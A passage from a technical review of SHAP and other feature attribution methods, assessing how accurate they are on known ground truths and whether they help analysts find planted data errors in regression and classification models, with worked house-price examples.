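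Marginal SHAP failed this check in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP mixes values from different rows, which creates new outliers that distort the comparison. But the researchers were explaining an outlier score, which is designed to react when values don't fit together, unlike a regression model that predicts house prices. They also knew the exact distribution of the data, so they could compute the conditional values without estimating how the features depend on one another.

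Under the same ideal conditions, conditional loss attributions limit how much blame can leak to a clean feature. For two features whose contributions follow bell curves, the algebra gives these changes when someone scrambles feature i:

- scrambled feature: sᵢ² + (sᵢ² + cᵢⱼ)²/sᵢ²
- clean feature: sᵢ² − (sᵢ² + cᵢⱼ)²/sᵢ²

In the example with a covariance of −7, the scrambled feature now gets 6.25 of the 8 units instead of 1, and the clean one gets 1.75 instead of 7. Since a square is never negative, the clean feature can't get more than half. But the leak is smaller than with marginal attributions only if the covariance is below −sᵢ², which is −4 here. With a covariance of −1, for example, the clean feature gets 1.75 units instead of 1.

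With real data, analysts have to estimate the conditional distribution, and this is hardest for the rows they care about. Zhao and colleagues describe a model, 10x₂, that ignores x₁. One of its 100 data rows has x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 5, far from every other value of x₁. Since no other row has x₁ = 5, the estimated average prediction for x₁ = 5 is that row's own prediction, 10. As a result, x₁ gets 5, half of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it. A typo often produces a value that appears nowhere else in the file, so a typo in an unused feature can get credit in the same way.

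Smoothing the data or assuming a particular distribution makes the estimates steadier, but Zhao and colleagues show that wrong assumptions introduce a different error. SHAP's tree software offers only the marginal version for the loss anyway.

Causal versions of SHAP use knowledge of which variables influence which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. The method needs at least a partial causal ordering of the features. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand rather than observed them. In the breakfast example, this removes the false link, so carbohydrates get no importance for diabetes. However, cc-Shapley requires a causal graph that covers all the relevant variables, which most machine-learning projects don't have.

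Even with a perfect causal graph, these methods measure the effect of changing a feature in the real world, which can differ from the effect of correcting its recorded value. Building an extension adds floor area and probably rooms, so area has a real indirect effect, but correcting a mistyped area doesn't add any rooms. A method that gives carbohydrates no importance would also hide the mistyped breakfast entry that made a patient with diabetes look healthy.

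Cickovic and Serafino suggest the simpler approach of combining correlated features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score for each. In an additive model, a group's loss attribution is the sum of its members' attributions. If a group contains every feature whose contribution is correlated with the scrambled feature's, the leaks cancel and the group's total rises by exactly 2sᵢ². In the example with a covariance of −7, the group would get 1 + 7 = 8, all of the blame. Any correlated feature left outside the group would still cause a leak.

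Grouping can also make some errors in single rows easier to see. Suppose a model adds two features that always satisfy x₂ = 1 − x₁. Their sum is always 1, so together they don't make predictions vary. *Joint Shapley values* (2021), which scores sets of features, reports a cancellation of this kind in a simulation. If someone records x₁ as 0.9 instead of 0.4, the sum is 1.5 and the group's SHAP value is 0.5, the size of the mistake. But the group's score would be the same if x₁ were right and x₂ were 0.5 too high, so someone still has to check both values against the original records.

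## How accurate are attributions when the right answer is known?

Researchers have checked attributions against both the model and the world it describes. With real data, they rarely know how much each feature truly contributes to the model's prediction or to the real outcome, so they construct cases where they do.

Some researchers invent the formula that produces the data. They might generate thousands of houses, set each price to 100 + 2 × area + 10 × rooms plus random noise, train a model on them and compare its attributions with the formula. Such a test covers the whole process from data to explanation, so a poor score doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose the trained model has learned 2.4 per square metre and only 2 per room. For the house of 150 square metres and 5 rooms, the SHAP values are then 120 and 2, but the formula gives 100 and 10. The SHAP values describe the model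 correctly, so the mismatch comes from what the model learned about house prices. The scores in the Bank of England staff simulation mixed errors in the model with errors in the attributions.

Other tests apply attribution methods to a model that people can read directly. If a model is a sum of separate terms, the value of each term is that feature's contribution, and training errors don't change this. A good score shows that the method describes this model accurately, but the method may do worse on a more complicated one.

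A third group makes a synthetic copy of a real dataset, which keeps realistic distributions without exposing private records. Researchers still have to define the true contributions with a formula or a reference method, because the copied data doesn't supply them.

For finding data errors, agreement with the model matters more than agreement with the world, because the error effect depends on the fitted model.

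### Models that people can read

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five methods on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. Each model was a sum of effects, some involving one feature and some several. When an effect combines two features, such as area × rooms, there is no obvious way to divide it between them, so the researchers added a method's values for both features and compared the total with the effect.

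They reject an older practice of comparing attributions with regression coefficients. By that standard, the correct SHAP values for the 150-square-metre, 5-room house would rank the two features backwards.

One of the real datasets, on Boston housing, was a regression problem. The table shows the average cosine distance between each method's contributions and the true ones, which is 0 when the two lists have the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated:

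| Method | Additive model with smooth curves | Additive neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SHAPR, a conditional version of SHAP | 0.111 | 0.209 |
| Partial dependence | 0.340 | 0.278 |
| MAPLE, a local linear method | 0.652 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.709 | 0.182 |

SHAP's near-perfect score follows almost entirely from its definition. When a model is a sum of separate effects, the marginal SHAP values of the features in an effect add up to that effect minus its average over the background data. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact SHAP values must match the true effects. The test confirms that the software computes SHAP values correctly. Conditional SHAP values may not match the true effects, because they share credit between correlated features.

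LIME also scored poorly partly because the researchers converted its slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. This works for a straight line but not for a curve. If a model contains the term x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9. The slope at that point is 6, so even a perfect local line gives 6 × 3 = 18. The difference is in the line's intercept, which this calculation leaves out.

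On the synthetic formulas, all five methods became less accurate as the number of features and the complexity of their interactions grew. SHAP's errors must come from approximation, because exact SHAP values would still have matched the right answers. This matters in practice because analysts usually work with approximations. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that methods whose contributions added up to nearly the right prediction did not necessarily get the individual contributions right.

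### Why correct SHAP values can have the wrong sign

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the attributions to draw conclusions about the data. A typical conclusion was that a feature with a positive SHAP value increases the outcome.

To test such claims, researchers simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features. They scored each application using a linear formula with known coefficients and approved those that scored high enough. They then trained a neural network that predicted 86% of the decisions correctly, and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. They checked whether the attributions had the same signs as the true effects, ranked the features in the same order, and identified the same features as most important. LIME did better than SHAP on all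 three measures. On signs and ranking, SHAP did no better than random numbers.

They repeated the test on 100 simpler datasets, with independent features and no noise. When there were more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the right sign less than half the time.

Perfect SHAP values would get about the same score, so this result is less serious than it sounds. In a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value depends partly on whether the feature is above or below its mean. If the coefficient for area is 2 and the mean is 100 square metres, a house of 60 square metres has a SHAP value of 2 × (60 − 100) = −80 for area, even though extra area raises the price. If half the rows lie below the mean, half the SHAP values have the opposite sign to the coefficient. Coefficients of zero probably explain why the score is below 50%. If the researchers drew whole numbers evenly from −10 to 10, about one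 coefficient in 21 was zero, and for those they required a SHAP value below 1% of the largest in the row. Even a good model would rarely meet that requirement, so the expected score would be about 48%.

Ragodos and colleagues make the same point about linear models and conclude that SHAP measures a feature's "situational importance", the effect of its value differing from the mean. Dividing each SHAP value by that difference raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. Much of the remaining error came from the model. Explanations were closer to the truth for networks that predicted better, but they were still imperfect for a nearly perfect predictor.

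One simulated applicant, John, shows the difference between the two problems. John is married, which slightly helps an application in the true formula, but the SHAP value for marriage was negative. Married is coded as 1 and unmarried as 0, so John is above the mean, and his distance from it cannot have reversed the sign. The network most likely learned the wrong sign for marriage, which had a true coefficient of only 0.1, compared with 5 for credit score.

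LIME has an advantage here because it estimates slopes. The researchers proved that, for a linear model with independent, normally distributed features, LIME recovers the true coefficients if it has enough samples and doesn't first sort the values into ranges. The loan decisions were yes or no, so the scores may not carry over to regression, but the argument about signs applies to any linear model.

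### Benchmarks with known formulas

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on three synthetic tasks. The tasks were classification into three classes, which limits what they can say about regression. Each had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the class. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true contributions, followed by the share of attribution that went to irrelevant features:

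| Task | SHAP | LIME | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64, 16% | 0.70, 17% | 0.71, 7% |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.51, 41% | 0.36, 62% | 0.52, 24% |
| Interactions | 0.47, 50% | 0.23, 63% | 0.53, 40% |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the network's slopes at a row by a matrix that summarises its slopes across the training data, which suppresses directions in which the network's output rarely changes. It led on both of these measures, but LIME was slightly better at picking out the most important features in the linear task. On two real datasets, Katakam replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. All the methods scored similarly, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data.

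SHAP's high scores for irrelevant features may be partly correct. Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so it must have memorised some of that noise, probably using the irrelevant features. If so, a faithful explanation should assign those features some importance. A method that filters out their importance may come closer to the true formula but describe the network less accurately.

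Katakam's definition of a true contribution also puts SHAP at a disadvantage. It multiplies the true formula's slope for a feature by that feature's distance from its mean. One of the formulas is x₀x₁ + x₂, where every feature has a mean of zero. If x₀x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is 1, this definition gives x₀ and x₁ a contribution of 1.5 each, so both rank above x₂. SHAP splits the product between x₀ and x₁ and gives them 0.75 each, so x₂ ranks first. SHAP would therefore score lower even if it explained the true formula exactly as SHAP's own definition requires.

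Katakam scored attributions only on the rows that the network classified correctly, because on the others the network may have used different features from the true formula. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it leaves out the misclassified rows, which matter most to someone investigating bad predictions.

In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia and de França (2024) tested explanation methods only on regression problems, using data generated from 100 physics equations and models ranging from linear regression to neural networks. They compared each method's explanation of the trained model with its explanation of the true equation, and checked whether small changes to a row caused large changes in its explanation. SHAP and partial effects, which are the model's slopes at the row, were the most robust. Integrated gradients was unstable only for tree-based models. It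 averages slopes, which reveal little about a tree because its predictions change in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

This design doesn't require choosing one definition of a true contribution, because each method is its own standard. The drawback is that the design rewards consistency. If a trained model matched the house formula exactly, partial effects and SHAP would both get perfect scores, even for a house where they rank area and rooms in opposite orders.

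Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, add a misleading feature instead. In their tabular example, the target is x₁ × sin(x₂), and x₃ is random noise during training. Before explaining the predictions, they replace x₃ with a multiple of the model's output plus a little noise. They report that SHAP and LIME are prone to crediting such features, which they count as a fault.

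If the model ignores x₃, however, exact marginal SHAP gives x₃ an attribution of zero whatever its value. If the attribution rises, either the approximation is rough or the trained model does respond to x₃, in which case the rise is correct. Tan and colleagues also count it against a method if changing a feature makes the attributions change in step with the model's output, though an analyst looking for a mistake would want them to.

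### A synthetic copy of flight data

Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), reported that SHAP explains predicted flight delays better than LIME. They started with records of 7.6 million European flights from 2019, each with 42 features. They sorted the flights into six clusters, picked 300 from each and made 100 altered copies of every flight picked, giving 180,000 rows. In the copies, they kept the original categories, such as airport codes, and made random changes that averaged zero to the numerical features. The resulting distributions were close to the originals.

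The researchers then drew each flight's delay at random from the range of delays in its cluster, so no formula links the delay to the features within a cluster. The data therefore contain no true feature contributions to recover.

The right answers came from a reference method called AddCBR, short for additive case-based reasoning. It predicts a flight's delay from the three most similar flights, then divides the prediction among the features in proportion to each feature's value times a weight:

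contribution of feature j = prediction × (value of j × weight of j) / (sum of value × weight over all features)

The weights are the overall feature importances from the boosted-tree model that SHAP and LIME explain. AddCBR's predictions were always within 1.22 minutes of that model's, but similar predictions don't guarantee that the formula divides them correctly, so AddCBR is a reference for comparison rather than a ground truth. If the weights are 0.8 for area and 0.2 for rooms, the formula divides the prediction of 450 for the house of 150 square metres and 5 rooms into 446 for area and 4 for rooms. With the same weights, recording the area as 0.015 hectares changes these contributions to 5 and 445, whereas the SHAP values would be 100 and 10 in either unit. The weights are also never negative, so a feature that lowers the prediction still gets a positive contribution if its value is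 positive.

Islam and colleagues compared rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top positions. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844, each with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the calculation used AddCBR's rank order as the measure of relevance, as the paper's description suggests, randomly shuffled features would average about 0.83, also with a standard deviation of about 0.04. So for individual flights, neither method seems to agree with AddCBR much better than chance. The rankings for the whole dataset agree more closely, with SHAP sharing all of AddCBR's top five features and LIME sharing three.

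Another test compared the variation in each feature with the variation in its contributions. It measured variation with the coefficient of quartile variation, (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles. AddCBR does well almost automatically because its contributions are proportional to the feature values. SHAP values are centred on zero, which can make the measure meaningless. For example, if floor areas have a mean of 100 and quartiles of 80 and 120, their coefficient is 40/200 = 0.2. Their SHAP values have quartiles of −40 and 40, so the coefficient's denominator is zero.

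In the most informative test, which didn't rely on AddCBR, the researchers multiplied one feature at a time by two to six and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Across the whole dataset, SHAP's top five features changed it by 27.0% on average and its bottom five by 16.0%. For LIME, the figures were 20.8% and 18.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Within single clusters, though, LIME separated strong features from weak ones about as well as SHAP did. Islam and colleagues suggest that LIME has trouble ranking features for a whole dataset because it was designed to explain individual predictions.

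### What SHAP values cannot reveal about a flexible model

Benchmarks show how methods perform on particular models, whereas the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a broad class of models. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions obey SHAP's sum rule. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

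The theorem concerns how the prediction changes when one feature varies within some range around its present value. It mainly assumes that some background data lie outside this range and that the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as many neural networks are. Then, for any behaviour within the range and any attribution, some model in the class has both. So the attribution alone cannot reveal how the prediction changes within the range.

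Two models that use only floor area show how this happens. Both predict 400 for a house of 150 square metres and 300 for houses of 100 and 200 square metres. Between 140 and 160 square metres, model A adds 2 for each extra square metre, while model B subtracts 2. Outside this range, each model's predictions follow straight lines to 300 at 100 and 200 square metres. If half the background houses have 100 square metres and half have 200, the average prediction is 300 for both models, so the SHAP value of area for the 150-square-metre house is 100 in both.

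Suppose the recorded area of 150 should have been 155, and the house sold for 410. Both models start with a residual of −10. Correcting the area raises model A's prediction to 410, for an error effect of 100 − 0 = 100. It lowers model B's prediction to 390, for an error effect of 100 − 400 = −300. The recorded area has the same SHAP value in both models, even though the mistake caused model A's residual and made model B's smaller.

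Bilodeau and colleagues show that any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two such behaviours can do no better than a coin toss in the worst case. In that case, its sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which it correctly recognises each behaviour, add up to at most 1.

The theorem doesn't show that training usually produces such models, and it doesn't apply to classes too simple to contain them, such as linear models. But even for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a, the researchers proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

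They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, including a regression dataset for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish. They used each attribution method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

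The first question was an unfair test of SHAP, because the researchers took a larger SHAP value as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output. As in the loan simulation, this rule would fail about half the time even with exact SHAP values for a linear model. The second question used only the size of the attribution, so misinterpreted signs don't explain SHAP's poor results there.

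Their alternative is to query the model directly, and they can calculate how many runs this takes. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. An analyst who already has a particular correction to test, such as changing 150 to 155, needs only one more run.

### A regression tree that misleads SHAP

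Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP's definition itself is flawed. One of their counterexamples is a regression tree with two features, each equal to 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They explain the last row, where both features are 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected predictions are:

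- nothing known: (−½ + 1½ + 1 + 1) / 4 = ¾
- only x₁ known: 1
- only x₂ known: (1½ + 1) / 2 = 1¼
- both known: 1

The SHAP value of x₁ is ½ × (1 − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1¼) = 0. The SHAP value of x₂ is ½ × (1¼ − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂. But the prediction is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so changing x₂ alone has no effect in this row, while changing x₁ alone changes the prediction.

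The flaw occurs with continuous features as well as those with two values. The researchers give one example with continuous features where the SHAP values are 0 and ½, and another where the prediction also changes without jumps.

SHAP's defenders can reply that it explains why the prediction is 1 instead of the average of ¾, whereas the critics ask which features have to keep their values for the prediction to stay the same. Learning that x₂ is 1 does raise the expected prediction when x₁ is unknown. The zero for x₁ is the average of a rise of ¼ in one order and a fall of ¼ in the other. Ragodos and colleagues also found that SHAP measures departures from an average rather than the effect of a change, which supports this reply.

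The reply defends SHAP as a description of the model, but an analyst looking for a data error needs an answer to the critics' question. Suppose x₁ should have been 0 and the true target is 1½. The recorded row has a residual of −½, and correcting x₁ removes it, so the error effect is ¼. If x₂ were also wrong, correcting it alone would not change the residual. An analyst who started with the feature with the larger SHAP value would still check x₂ first.

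Létoffé and colleagues propose a score that keeps the Shapley formula but assigns 1 to a set of features if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, which correctly answers the critics' question. In regression, the analyst also has to decide how far the prediction must move to count as changed.

This doesn't identify data errors either. In the house model, keeping the prediction within a small tolerance requires holding both area and rooms constant, so each feature gets ½ for every house, regardless of which value is wrong or how large the mistake is.

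### A perfect score on a wrong record

Row (a) lists 7 rooms for a house that has 4, and its area of 150 square metres is correct. The benchmark by Carmichael and Scheirer would calculate the right answer from the record with the error still in it, giving 2 × 150 = 300 for area and 10 × 7 = 70 for rooms. The SHAP values are 100 and 30. Adding back the average contributions of 200 and 40 gives 300 and 70, so the measured error is zero. If the record were corrected, the right answer would be 300 and 40, and SHAP would again match it exactly.

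The score is perfect in both cases because it measures whether SHAP recovers how the model used the recorded values. None of these benchmarks includes a recorded value that the researchers knew to be wrong.

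## Have explanations helped find errors planted on purpose?

Some researchers have planted faults and checked whether explanations revealed them. Most of these experiments used classifiers, which predict a category instead of a quantity, and several used images instead of tables. In one well-known set of tests, explanations revealed a planted background but not planted wrong labels, although both faults were in the training data.

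### A false background and false labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to distinguish pictures of birds from pictures of dogs. To plant a misleading pattern, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background. It distinguished skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals.

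They then applied fifteen attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME. For an image, an attribution is a map with a score for each part of the picture. The researchers compared each map with a reference map that put all the weight on the background. They used a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and was almost zero for random maps. SHAP scored 0.58 and LIME 0.59, though two other methods scored below 0.1. A second reference map weighted the background by the attributions it received when no animal was present, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. That comparison is easier, because it partly tests whether a method's attributions are consistent with each other. Even so, most of the maps clearly highlighted the background.

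For the other fault, they swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. They then compared two maps of a mislabelled picture, one from a network trained with the wrong label and one from a network trained with the right label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the attribution method. An analyst would have little chance of spotting the wrong label from the map, especially without a correct version to compare it with.

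The difference comes from how much each fault changed the network. Every training picture had a misleading background, so the network learned to rely on backgrounds, and attributions describe what a network relies on. A single wrong label among many pictures hardly changes what the network learns. Similarly, one wrong sale price among thousands would barely change the house model's coefficients, so the attributions for that house would look normal.

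Adebayo and colleagues also tested inputs of the wrong kind by giving pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs. Some of the maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothes, although the two sets of maps usually ranked the pixels in nearly unrelated orders. People who only glance at such maps could miss that something is wrong. But the entire picture was the error in this test, so there was no single bad value to find.

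The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods, which did not include SHAP or LIME. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
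|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, even though the maps had revealed nothing about the labels. They mostly cited its wrong predictions to explain their ratings. The maps revealed the misleading backgrounds, and most participants noticed that the highlighted areas were not what they expected, but some still recommended the model affected by them. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they can recognise dogs, and that people might use explanations more in an unfamiliar task.

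### Census records with too many 38-year-olds

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted errors in American census records from 1994. They replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age in the data, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. They then trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Because only high earners received the false age, the models' predicted chance of a high income spiked at 38.

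Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data, five using SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model and six using a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read each feature's contribution directly. Only four of the eleven noticed a problem with the ages, even though the researchers asked them about the relationship between age and income and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

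The study covered six issues, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average. This overstates how well they found planted errors, because two of the issues did not involve altered data. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. Eight recognised that they could not reliably improve the model from explanations of 20 misclassified people, which is close to what an analyst does when reading SHAP values for a few bad predictions. The other four issues were changes to the table:

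- false ages, which four people noticed
- three different names for federal employees, which one person noticed
- two columns with the same information about education, which three people noticed
- arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours, which three people noticed

That makes 11 successes out of a possible 44.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed some participants plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few people in any group said they were suspicious of the data or the tools. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready to deploy.

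All eleven data scientists had an explanation tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools helped. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) pointed out this gap and tested the false ages again with a comparison group.

They began with simulated users. They drew many smaller datasets from the census records, put the false ages into some of them, and trained a classifier on each. They then trained another program to judge whether a dataset contained the fault. The program saw a set of rows with the classifier's predictions, either with explanations or without. Afterwards, the researchers recruited 80 people online, 20 for each condition, and showed them scatter plots covering 1,000 rows. Each person practised on 15 datasets with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

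| Explanation | Program, 1 row | Program, 10 rows | Program, 100 rows | Program, 1,000 rows | People, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2 | 84.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 55.2 | 56.9 | 64.5 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| None | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

SHAP and GAM explanations clearly contained evidence of the fault, but the explanation for a single row was only slightly better than no explanation. A high SHAP value for age is unremarkable in one person aged 38, and the spike is visible only when that person is compared with people aged 37 and 39.

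People also did better with SHAP or GAM than without an explanation, and the difference was statistically significant. The 27-point gap between SHAP and no explanation may exaggerate the benefit, though. If half the datasets contained the fault, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people without an explanation did worse than chance, and SHAP's advantage over guessing was about 17 points.

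LIME probably did badly because it fits a straight line around each row. If the prediction rises at 38 and falls again at 39, a line through that region is almost flat. LIME's standard software also sorts numerical values into ranges, which would put 38 in the same range as its neighbours.

Chen and colleagues also asked people whether increasing a given feature would raise the model's prediction. Participants answered correctly 69% of the time with LIME, 41% with SHAP and 49% with no explanation. This question matters for data errors because an analyst who suspects that a recorded value is too low needs to know which way a correction would move the prediction.

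The false ages were especially easy for SHAP to reveal because they depended on income. If the researchers had set the ages of a random 10% of all people to 38, the error would not have made that age predict a high income, so there would have been no upward spike. An average value can then hide the error, as it did in row (b).

A simpler check might also have found the false ages. Normally, perhaps 3% of high earners would be any given age, but because of the fault, more than 10% are listed as 38. A bar chart of their ages would show this without a model, but neither study compared SHAP with one. The simulated users also had a whole dataset in which to recognise a fault they had been trained on, which is easier than finding an unknown wrong value in one row.

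Experience may affect how people use SHAP plots. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists use SHAP to explore a classifier trained on Titanic passenger records. Novices tended to follow the plots, while experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP selectively. On ten questions about the data and the model, novices averaged 81% and experts 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't show which approach finds bad data better. But a novice who follows the plots is unlikely to look for an error that the plots don't make obvious.

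### Broken features in an advertising model

A company that runs a model continuously can compare explanations from before and after a problem began. Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) did this at Meta in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*. They used classifiers that output the probability that a person will click on something or respond to it in another way. The inputs include ordinary columns, lists of ID numbers, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other models produce.

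Finding a fault quickly matters because these models keep learning from their own results. If a broken feature makes an item look too attractive, the system shows it to more people, who don't click. The next version of the model then trains on those results.

The researchers used feature ablation instead of SHAP. They replaced one feature with a fixed default value and measured how much the predicted probability changed. If p is the original probability and p̃ is the probability after the replacement, the feature's score for one row is

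log(p̃ / p) when the model predicts a click, and log((1 − p̃) / (1 − p)) when it doesn't.

The researchers calculated each feature's overall importance by multiplying the median size of its nonzero scores by the share of rows where its score was nonzero. They did this for rows from the problem period and for rows from the same hour on the previous day. They then ranked the features by how much their importance had changed and gave the top 30 to an expert. For a model with a thousand features, using 10,000 rows from each period takes about 20 million model runs.

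They tested this on 11 cases of corrupted features and compared it with a method that needs less compute and ranks features by how much their correlation with the prediction changed. The table shows some of the cases. A feature counts as "found" if the method ranked it in the top 30.

| Fault | Change in average prediction | Corrupted features | Found by importance | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
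| Values doubled | −0.78% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Values cubed | −7.28% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random features set to default in all rows | −5.33% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random features set to default in half the rows | −5.23% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two important and two unimportant features set to default in all rows | −8.01% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Most recent half of an ID list removed | −0.02% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Embeddings corrupted | −8.81% | 2 | 2 | not tested |

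Across all the cases, the importance method found 15 of 22 corrupted features (68%), and the correlation method found 7 of 20 (35%). The importance method found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while the correlation method did so in half of them. If the model had a thousand features, a random list of 30 would include any particular feature 3% of the time.

Comparing importance with the earlier period helped expose the two corrupted embeddings. Both had very little importance on a normal day, so nobody would have suspected them from an ordinary ranking. After the fault, one embedding's importance rose from 0.0029 to 0.6282 and the other's from 0.0082 to 1.1794, and they took the top two places in the ranking. The method scored the features without using observed clicks. Attributions that ignore the target can therefore help find a fault when analysts compare them over time, even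 though they cannot explain one row's residual.

Many of the misses follow from the definition of importance. If a failure sets a feature to its default value in every row, replacing it with the default changes nothing, and its importance falls to zero. The drop equals the feature's earlier importance, so an unimportant feature's importance changes very little and the feature stays low in the ranking. Missing such a failure is often harmless, since setting any feature of below-median importance to its default changed the average prediction by 0.12% on average, and by at most 1%.

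But a change in importance doesn't measure how much damage an error does. When the researchers removed the most recent half of an ID list, the method flagged that feature even though the average prediction had barely changed. If an unrelated event had caused a prediction problem at the same time, the feature could have been mistaken for the cause. Decker and colleagues raise a similar objection to commercial tools from Amazon and Google that monitor attributions. It is unclear when a change in attributions reliably means that a model has become less accurate.

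Corrupted features filled only 15 of the 330 places in the eleven lists of 30, so experts had to narrow the lists down by checking where each feature came from and what else had happened at the time. When Vishnampet and colleagues used the method as a continuous alarm, it had low precision because it was hard to tell corrupted features from real changes in behaviour. They still found it useful once they knew something had gone wrong.

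### False readings in a nuclear reactor

Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, planted false readings in a regression task and applied SHAP to the prediction error. The signals came from a small research reactor at Purdue University. A neural network trained only on data from normal operation used the previous 30 seconds of eight signals to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The neutron count tracks the reactor's power.

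The researchers imitated an attacker who makes a running reactor look as if it is shutting down. They replaced some of the signals with recordings from a real shutdown. They replaced only the neutron count in the simplest version, added its rate of change in another, and also added the positions of the three control rods in the most elaborate one. The true signals still showed a reactor running at steady power.

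The size of the prediction error was enough to detect most of the attack. Using averages over 5 and 60 seconds, the system correctly classified about 93% of the seconds in the test data with false signals, and it raised false alarms in less than 1% of normal seconds. SHAP was used afterwards to help identify which signals were false.

The false signals got negative values, meaning that they reduced the error, and the true signals got values near zero. This happened because the neutron count, which the network was trying to predict, was also false. The other false signals came from the same recorded shutdown, so they agreed with the false count and helped the network predict it.

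The same thing can happen in the house file. Suppose a house of 150 square metres with 5 rooms sold for 450, but a clerk copies the area and price from a neighbouring house of 60 square metres that sold for 250. The record now has an area of 60, 5 rooms and a price of 250. The model predicts 100 + 120 + 50 = 270, so the residual is only 20. With the background data used for loss attributions earlier, the results are:

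| | Recorded correctly? | SHAP value | Loss attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | No | −80 | −12,400 |
| Rooms | Yes | 10 | +875 |

The wrong area appears helpful because it matches the wrong price, and the correct room count appears harmful. Correcting only the area would raise the prediction to 450 and the residual to 200. An analyst who checked the feature with the positive value would therefore check the room count, which is the only correct feature.

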